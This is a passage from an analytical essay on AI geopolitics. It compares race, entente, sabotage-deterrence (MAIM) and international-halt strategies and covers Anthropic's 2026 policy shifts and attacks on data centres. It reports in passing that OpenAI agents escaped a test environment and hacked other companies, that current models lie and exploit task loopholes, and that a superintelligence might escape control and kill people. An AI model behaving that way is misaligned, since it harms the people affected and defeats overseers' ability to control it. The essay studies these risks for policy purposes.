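In that June essay, the coalition consists of sovereign states that share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. Private companies still develop the models, under regulation. Aschenbrenner also wants allies, but would replace the competing American laboratories with one government-led project.

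Aschenbrenner also wants the lead in order to win, and would leave any treaty until afterwards. Anthropic wants the lead to shape the rules and bargain from strength. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts now, but expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

The two plans differ most over what happens to rivals afterwards. Aschenbrenner would leave China's government alone once it gave up its own project. Amodei is more generous in that he would eventually admit any country that met the coalition's standards, but those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression. He hopes the coalition could contain the regimes that refuse and limit what they do to their own people. He also raises the possibility of a stronger position, that people can't accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. The Chinese Communist Party could conceivably accept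 Aschenbrenner's terms, but it might lose power under Amodei's, so it has more reason to resist the coalition while it still can.

Amodei asks for so much because, even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each autocracy could still use it to make revolt by its own people hopeless. His case therefore doesn't rest entirely on a decisive strategic advantage. But a head start for the democracies wouldn't prevent this repression by itself. China would get powerful AI a year or two later and could build the same surveillance state, unless the coalition used its advantage to stop it.

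He also worries about what democracies would do with the lead. He ranks them second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors most likely to seize power with AI, and ranks AI companies fourth. He writes that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons at home, and suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for those that the military uses abroad. Rules like these would reduce the danger of a coup that Katzke and Futerman see in a national project, but only if they were in force before the weapons were in use.

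### Tegmark's objection

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente within days of Amodei publishing *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race". Unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Tegmark reads Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing. He thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety.

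Tegmark says this argument doesn't depend on exactly when AGI arrives, so long as it probably arrives before anyone has solved the problem of control. His main evidence was the state of alignment research in 2024, most of which, in his view, trained models not to *say* harmful things rather than not to *want* harmful things. He challenged readers to publish a plan for controlling an AGI built from language models and other software. One commenter suggested training the system on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before it became capable enough to fool its evaluators. Tegmark answered that the plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on risk, which people insist on for much less dangerous technology.

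He wants countries to develop what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals, as fast as possible. National regulators would approve it as they approve medicines. AGI would have to wait until developers could quantify its risk, as jet engine makers do when they show that an engine has less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. The United States and China would each adopt such standards to protect themselves, then press other countries to follow.

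Tegmark's argument therefore requires both governments to believe that an AGI they built themselves might escape their control, but it doesn't require either to be generous. If Beijing thought control was easy, it would build one out of self-interest, and Washington would again face the situation Amodei starts from, with a rival building AGI.

Amodei gives the entente's reply in his January essay. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He doesn't see how anyone could convince them to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. He also thinks control is possible. His case needs both claims, because if nobody can control AGI, it makes little difference who builds it and the West gains nothing by building it sooner, and if control is possible but China would agree to wait, the West has no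 need to hurry.

The commenter who answered Tegmark's challenge thought the central disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger, and guessed that Amodei considers the second much more likely. The guess fits what Amodei wrote later. In January 2026 he described AI-enabled totalitarianism as possibly the default outcome within China, but insisted that nobody could show from theory alone that misalignment is probable.

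### What changed in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. A pause now depends on the company having a lead and on the risk being material. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions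 to avoid slowing development*.

In February, Anthropic dropped the premise that it could keep its models safe enough regardless of what competitors did. Its new policy applies the logic of the entente to a single company, since only a front-runner can stop without falling behind. But when several companies are within a few months of each other, none has enough of a lead to do so, and a policy of this kind excuses all of them from pausing just when the race is closest. As a remedy, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies govern every frontier developer, and it promised to follow stricter recommendations whenever it could be confident that its competitors were following them too.

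On 4 June Anthropic published evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. In one recurring test, each new model tries to make a small AI training program run faster. A model from May 2025 averaged a threefold speed-up, and one from April 2026 reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

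In another experiment, Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

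Anthropic concluded that AI systems able to design their own successors might arrive before most institutions were ready for them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

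This was a striking change from January, when Amodei had called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". The forecast had barely changed, however. In January he already thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, though he described this as an intuition, and by June the company had measurements to support it.

Anthropic was also now willing to work on the missing enforcement, and promised to help "build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It could do this without expecting China to cooperate, since preparing for inspections can be worthwhile even if a treaty is unlikely. February's retreat and June's proposal both follow from the belief that nobody will slow down alone.

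Amodei also changed his position on domestic law in his June essay. In January he wanted governments to begin with transparency and add stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here", mainly because a new Claude model had proved very good at finding weaknesses in software. He now wanted compulsory outside testing for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

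Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Its remedies include fines, bans on deployment and limits on models already in use. None of them directly limits how fast a company may train the next model, so the framework would make companies more careful but not necessarily slower. Amodei thought governments might need tougher measures "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, but he didn't want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

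*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the companies those two work for had endorsed the letter.

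About 10% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, against 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but thought the letter played down the danger. The signers hoped to use that time partly for security measures and oversight, but Soares doubts that either would restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

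By September Anthropic had paused parts of its own training and was calling for coordinated pacing. A partial pause sets a company back much less than a full stop, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a competitor close behind. That month, the legislators behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to work together. They wrote in a letter posted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

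### The company's interest

Anthropic sells AI and also wants the world to be ready to slow its development. Its call for a pause option came days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats the timing as grounds for suspicion. Tegmark had already hinted at a motive in 2024 by observing that tobacco and oil companies also found creative arguments against regulation.

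Anthropic might gain from these policies. Limits on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and a worldwide slowdown would help it stay near the front by holding everyone roughly where they were. Much of the evidence for automated research also comes from the company's internal records.

Anthropic has answered the charge largely by asking governments to regulate it. It supported disclosure laws in California and New York that exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the laws apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors. It then asked for an authority that could block its own models. Amodei acknowledges it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to warn people about AI companies, but he thinks their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. He also says people are worried because the risks are real, and rejects the idea that the industry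 merely needs better marketing.

Asking for a regulator that can stop its products is at least a risky way for Anthropic to advertise them. But some of its other requests don't hurt its business. A ban on selling chips to China would reduce sales for chipmakers such as Nvidia, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's own models from copying.

None of this settles whether the premises are true. Who profits from export controls has no bearing on whether they produce a lead. The company's interest matters most where outsiders have to rely on its own account, such as how near its models are to automating research, or whether a risk is material enough to justify a pause. Anthropic plans to submit its risk reports to independent reviewers, which should help with both, but under a voluntary policy the company still decides whether to pause.

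### A lead and a slowdown at the same time

In the same few weeks of summer 2026, Amodei signed the pacing letter and called for a crackdown on distillation, warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States (Willison, 2026). These aims are consistent for a front-runner. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. The difference in capability stays the same, but China now needs 24 months to close it. A lead also gives the United States something to bargain with and time to respond if China cheats.

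The same offer is less attractive to China, which would have to accept second place while the coalition withheld the chips it needs to catch up. China might still agree if it feared losing control of AI, or if it expected the coalition's lead to become a runaway advantage without a deal. The coalition could improve the offer by selling chips to China, but that would give up the controls that produced the lead. Amodei's coalition promises chips and other benefits to its members, who have to reject AI-powered repression. A Chinese government that agreed to slow its AI development but kept its surveillance state would therefore not receive them.

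Timing is a harder problem. Anthropic expects talks with China to be most productive when the United States has a large lead, which under Anthropic's own target may not happen until 2028. It also expects transformative AI to have arrived by then, and automated research might come earlier. Negotiators who wait for that lead may therefore begin after the period in which slowing down would have mattered most. Beginning now would mean negotiating with a lead of only months, which Anthropic considers a weak position.

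Someone who accepts Anthropic's evidence about automated research should probably accept the weaker position and start talks, unless they are very confident that alignment will go well. In the meantime, the coalition can keep its chip controls and start building a system for verifying an agreement, which will take time whatever the terms are.

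## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that a country with a long lead will be able to use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue instead that a state falling badly behind would attack the leader's AI projects, and that the prospect of such attacks could keep everyone from racing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

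Their argument has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than any rival could answer them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence.
2. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger every other state too. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it works or fails.
3. Building superintelligence takes huge data centres and scarce chips, and the companies doing it have poor security. Rivals can watch such a project and damage it.
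4. They will threaten to do so, and will carry out the threat if a bid for dominance seems close to succeeding.
5. A government that expects this has nothing to gain from the bid, so it holds back.

Aschenbrenner also accepts the first step, but takes it as a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's temptation to attack as an objection to racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors base a policy on the same temptation. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

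The case for deterrence is stronger if advanced AI is expected soon. A government is unlikely to risk war over a system it doesn't expect until 2050, and the argument's third step may hold only while AI needs so many chips.

Critics have questioned the first step. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China has stayed within about six months of the United States, that it could probably steal a model it couldn't build, and that nuclear states could harden their arsenals. In a reply beneath the article, a defender of MAIM accepted that nobody would have much reason to attack if the gap were sure to stay small, but argued that once AI takes over AI research, the leader might do years of work in those six months. The defender added that stealing the leader's model could count as sabotage, since it closes the gap.

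### A prediction and a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they make the standoff more stable. Either claim could be right without the other. Rivals might inevitably sabotage each other and end up in a war that everyone should have tried to prevent, or they might never think of sabotage unprompted, and someone could still argue that they should.

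The paper says MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. This claim is more plausible about their vulnerability than about their intentions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the institute where Barnett and Scher wrote their case for a halt, asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, found that American officials still assumed they could stay ahead, and that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching.

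Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying gives

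$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

If a reader gave each step a probability of 80%, the combined probability would be just over one half. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and they describe something messier than deterrence, because Delaney's second step requires attacks that do real damage. Under perfect deterrence, nobody would have to attack.

The recommendation depends on what one compares it with. Delaney imagines a standoff that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a negotiated slowdown, and a world where China does nothing while the United States races ahead. To rank these outcomes, a reader has to decide how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would improve the odds of solving alignment, and how good a future shared with the Chinese government could be. A reader might accept a serious risk of war to get a long delay if they think alignment is nearly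 hopeless without one, but wouldn't if they expect alignment to go well.

### The rest of the strategy

The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. A worried state would begin with espionage and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and turn to physical attacks on AI facilities only if those failed. The top rung is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each rung gives the other government a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to discuss the ladder in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

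Terrorists have no data centres to lose, so this kind of deterrence does little against them. The paper proposes nonproliferation for them instead. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, companies would guard their models against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. The paper also calls for competitiveness, which includes making more chips in the United States and bringing AI into the armed forces. States could keep competing in everything short of a bid for dominance.

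Nonproliferation can conflict with deterrence, because a company that secures its models against all theft may also shut out the foreign spies whose reports are supposed to reassure Beijing. This is the problem behind Barnett and Scher's band of security.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect to delay superintelligence indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that MAIM would have to last some years, until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. If people then chose to let AI automate AI research, they could do it slowly and under supervision, without a rival close behind.

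### Alignment and trust

Aschenbrenner's case depends on alignment taking months, and the case for a long halt depends on it taking much longer. The threat of sabotage makes sense either way. Suppose Chinese officials think the United States has a 90% chance of controlling its superintelligence. They expect a 90% chance of American domination and a 10% chance of a disaster that reaches China too. Either outcome gives them a reason to stop the project, so they would still want to stop it if the odds were reversed. They would have no such reason only if they thought an American superintelligence would be both well controlled and of little use against China.

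But the harder alignment is, the longer the standoff has to last. If the research takes five years, two hostile governments have to go on threatening each other's data centres for five years without a fatal mistake. Barnett and Scher think the research could take decades.

MAIM also requires less trust than a treaty. Beijing doesn't have to believe an American promise to stop if it can see what American companies are doing and damage their work. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could catch cheats and stop them, and deterrence would give them that ability.

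They would still need some trust, because a threat only works if the other side believes that giving in will spare it. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own. A Chinese government that wanted the Americans to slow down would probably have to visibly slow down too.

### Seeing a rival's project

Jason Ross Arnold thinks states will often misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. American spies might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and set off an attack on a harmless project. Or they might count every chip correctly but miss a new design that made those chips far more powerful.

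Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as evidence that the second mistake can happen. The Chinese company used much less money and equipment than American developers, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Being surprised by a cheap model is not the same as missing a superintelligence, but it suggests that satellite pictures of data centres won't be enough to detect one.

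China can also monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. American laboratories have lax security and work in an open society, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state that keeps its own people under heavy surveillance. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which partly offsets this advantage. A spy who can tell how far a laboratory has progressed can often copy its methods too, so a government that tolerated spying for the sake of stability could be giving away its lead.

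Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whatever strategy their governments adopt, and that MAIM helps because a government can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state must know that its rival has crossed a line before it can threaten a response, and it needs the inspections to know that. But the plan is not entirely circular, since outsiders can already find the largest data centres. A state could demand access to those by threatening them, without knowing exactly what ran inside, although some of the facilities it threatened would have done nothing dangerous. MIRI recognises this option but expects states to resist it as blackmail.

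### Drones over data centres

On 1 March 2026, in the opening days of its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf with drones. This was the first public demonstration of what an air attack does to a large commercial data centre. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

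*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the Iranian strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. It says it is highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati sites. Nobody has established whether the strikes affected any American military computing.

In September AWS announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Kahn explains that data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders on the ground, but that much of their cooling and power equipment is exposed. An attacker can therefore shut a site without reaching the servers.

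That supports the premise that attack is cheaper than defence, at least for an unprotected building. It is weaker evidence about a whole AI programme. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that AWS customers moved their work to other regions, and a developer with spare chips elsewhere could do the same. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM answer that only a few frontier data centres matter. Both could be right, since interrupting one training run requires hitting far fewer targets than stopping a country from ever trying again.

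Iran was also already at war when it struck sites in two small neighbouring states. China would be starting a conflict with a nuclear power if it bombed a data centre in Texas. The strikes are therefore much better evidence that such attacks can work than that a government would order one in peacetime.

They also illustrate Arnold's worry about mistaken targets. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites were doing military work, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move computing between regions. A building used to train a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one used to answer shoppers' questions.

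Governments and companies have begun to think about protecting data centres. Jones (2026) notes in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that the Gulf states have put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official quoted by Kahn, has suggested that sites there may need missile defences. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier sites are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a country that tried would lose time in the race. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined military project would manage to bury its sites or would spread its training over many places. If they are right, the third step of the argument for MAIM may hold for only a few years.

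### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Sabotage can deter a government by denial, which convinces it that its project will fail, or by punishment, which convinces it that the harm it would suffer in response outweighs the benefits of success. MAIM starts with denial, since most of the steps on its escalation ladder target the AI project itself. MIRI doubts that sabotage can disrupt AI projects enough for denial to work. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version if a run is spoiled. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

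War games described by MIRI support the same conclusion. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. MIRI's essay acknowledges that the sample is small. Players also can't know how well real sabotage would work, so the outcome partly reflects the organisers' assumptions.

In an earlier commentary, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that a government gives up its project if it obeys the threat, and loses the same project if it defies the threat and suffers an attack. It may as well try. Let $p$ be the chance that sabotage stops the bid, $G$ the value of succeeding, and $L$ whatever the state loses in a failed attempt beyond what it would have given up anyway. The bid is worth making if $(1-p)G > pL$, so the threat deters only if

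$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain from success is nine times the loss from failure ($L$), sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter, and if the gain is 99 times the loss, more than 99% of the time. RAND objects that $L$ may be close to zero, in which case almost no real threat would be reliable enough. A rival can raise $L$ by threatening things other than the AI project, but that is deterrence by punishment, which MIRI considers more likely to lead to war.

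MIRI notes that leaders who dislike risk might give up a bid that is likely to fail, even when the expected-value calculation favours it. Fear of losing control also lowers $G$, since a superintelligence that might turn against its makers is worth less to them. MAIM doesn't depend on pessimism about alignment, but it works better if the leaders it is meant to deter are pessimistic.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that races anyway. That government would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their harshest threats for the most dangerous methods. If it carried on, everyone else would at least know what it wanted. This is a good reason to make the threats, but it is weaker than the claim that no government will dare to race.

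They could also emphasize delay more. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back seven, it no longer leads, and getting superintelligence at the same time as a rival is worth far less than being the only one to have it. Sabotage could therefore remove the reason to hurry even if it never stopped a project. It would have to set the leader back by at least the length of its lead, and the saboteur would have to be able to repeat it.

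### Keeping the conflict small

China might not dare to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Before crippling an American project, a Chinese leader would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war now against the risk of American domination later. The United States could further discourage sabotage by promising massive retaliation. One defender of MAIM concedes that such a promise would protect a project much as hardening its data centre would, but says it would be destabilising.

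Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared what they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under MAD, a country that suspects an attack can wait, because enough of its missiles would survive for it to strike back. A country that waits too long under MAIM may face a superintelligence that can block any response. In the scenario Arnold describes, each side thinks the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is close, so each is tempted to attack first.

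Hendrycks and Khoja say critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has hundreds. Iran is also a poor example of preemption settling a dispute, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran by the following March.

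They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. A government may well hesitate to spend billions on a project that keeps failing mysteriously. However, they want the early, limited attacks to serve as a warning that the other side has gone too far. An anonymous attack can't do that, because the victim has to know who is objecting, and to what, before it can negotiate. An attack that makes this clear is also more likely to provoke retaliation than an anonymous one.

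Their broader reply is that superintelligence will tempt states to attack each other whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and that MAIM gives those states some rules. This is persuasive if governments already see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mazarr found in 2026 that they don't, and if he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could lead them to see it that way.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would monitor Chinese progress, keep up with it, and spread out and protect its infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather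 than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr bases his plan on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no moment when one country can suddenly dominate the rest. He admits that a single clear threshold could change the situation. Evidence Anthropic published in June 2026 about AI speeding up its own development makes the gradual path somewhat less certain, though faster research doesn't guarantee a sudden military advantage.

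The disagreement affects how data centres should be built. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should build in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can observe the work and intervene without missiles. A government that prefers to race should harden its sites, spread out its training and promise severe retaliation. Aschenbrenner's locked-down project would follow the advice for racing, and Beijing would see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

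### The red line and the clock

Hendrycks and his co-authors draw their main red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved. This could start an intelligence explosion. MIRI objects that laboratories approach it gradually. A developer might automate the coding, then the experiments, then the choice of experiments, with no single step seeming worth a war. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude was already writing most of the company's new code while people still directed the research, and it isn't obvious how much more the company could have automated before a Chinese analyst should have called it a recursion.

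Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Courts also enforce vague laws, such as those that require people to be "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and want governments to make their lines more precise through continuing talks. But a government that orders an attack on a power grid knows it has done so, while it may not know that a private laboratory has stopped needing its researchers.

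Even if the line is clear, states need enough time to act after a rival crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the period from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. The critics they answer think it might take days or weeks.

Suppose country A hands its AI research over to AI, and the intelligence explosion that follows produces superintelligence three months later. If country B takes two months to detect this and decide what to do, it has one month in which sabotage can still take effect. If it takes four, B's leaders give the order when A has had superintelligence for a month and may be able to defeat the attack. B succeeds only if

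$$d + s < T,$$

where $d$ is the time it takes to detect and decide, $s$ the time the sabotage takes to work, and $T$ the length of the explosion.

If B takes two months to detect A's work and decide how to respond, it could still prevent most of the progress. If the pace of research doubles every month, A does one unit of work in the first month, two in the second and four in the third. After two months it has done three of the seven units, or about 43%. But the remaining month gives B little time to work through an escalation ladder. If each step takes two weeks to have an effect and get an answer, B can try only two, so it may prefer to start with a harsher one.

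If B needs four months, it can't wait for A to cross the line. To keep the same one-month margin, it would have to start its assessment two months before A crossed, while A was still doing nothing forbidden. B would then have to judge A by its preparations, which is where Arnold expects the most dangerous mistakes. An explosion lasting a year would leave even this slower B eight months to act, but one lasting two weeks would be too fast for B at either speed.

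A's decision depends on how fast it *thinks* B is. If A believes B needs four months but B needs only two, A goes ahead and B attacks, although both governments acted sensibly on what they knew. B could avoid this by showing A how quickly it can detect a recursion, but it might have to reveal its spies to do so.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place for frontier training. A rival can see a chip factory more easily than it can tell what a model is doing, and would have longer to respond. But states would give up much of the AI progress that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to allow. Threatening to sabotage anyone who gathers enough chips is close to enforcing a halt by force, which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed in TIME in 2023. He wanted an international moratorium whose members would be willing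 to bomb a data centre that broke it.

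## The case for an international halt

Most people who have since called for a halt do not mention bombing. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the signers include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* notes that the organisers' polling found 64% support for the statement and 5% for the status quo.

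Yudkowsky's own claim is much stronger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. A critical review on Lawfare, a security and law site, quotes the full sentence.

The Statement and the book recommend much the same thing, but they rest on different beliefs about alignment. This difference affects how much the case for stopping depends on China.

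### What each version assumes about alignment

A signer of the Statement needs to believe that nobody can yet show superintelligence would be safe, and that the chance of disaster is large enough to justify waiting. Someone who put that chance at 10% and expected alignment to go well could still sign. Even someone with no worries about alignment could sign, since the preamble also mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties. The second condition would keep the prohibition in force after researchers had solved alignment, until the public agreed to lift it.

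The book's premise is that a superintelligence built with present methods and understanding will almost certainly escape human control and kill everyone, whoever builds it. The premise leaves open whether someone could invent safer methods. The case for a temporary halt therefore also assumes that researchers can find such methods before the halt breaks down. Anyone who thought alignment was impossible would want a permanent ban.

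Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, summarise the reasoning behind this pessimism in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Developers train an AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The training automatically adjusts up to trillions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can set a goal by editing them by hand. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. Harder problems may appear only when a system is so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake. If such a system's goals don't specifically include human survival, it might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

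These are good reasons to doubt that developers will succeed, but weaker reasons to be nearly certain that they will fail, since a method can work even if nobody fully understands it.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues comes from the institute most associated with predictions of near-certain doom, but governments don't need to share that certainty to accept the case for it. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that this is already unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

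### Who builds it, and who else stops

The book's premise makes it almost irrelevant which country is ahead. Suppose an American official values a controlled American superintelligence at 100, a controlled Chinese one at 20 and loss of control at zero. (The numbers are invented.) If the chance of losing control is 10% for either country, an American project is worth 90 and a Chinese one 18, so it matters enormously who finishes first. If the chance is 99%, the two projects are worth 1 and 0.2. With $c$ for the chance of losing control, and $U$ and $R$ for the values of a controlled American and a controlled rival superintelligence, the difference is

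$$(1-c)(U-R),$$

which shrinks to nothing as $c$ approaches one. The official can go on thinking that a Chinese victory would be terrible. There would just be very little chance of anyone's victory.

At 10%, the official still cares a great deal about who wins, and will agree to stop only if China is likely to stop too. Suppose a halt that both countries keep is worth 95, because superintelligence arrives safely but late. If the United States stops and China doesn't, China builds it. With $r$ for the chance that China keeps the halt, stopping is better than building if

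$$95r + (1-c)R(1-r) > (1-c)U.$$

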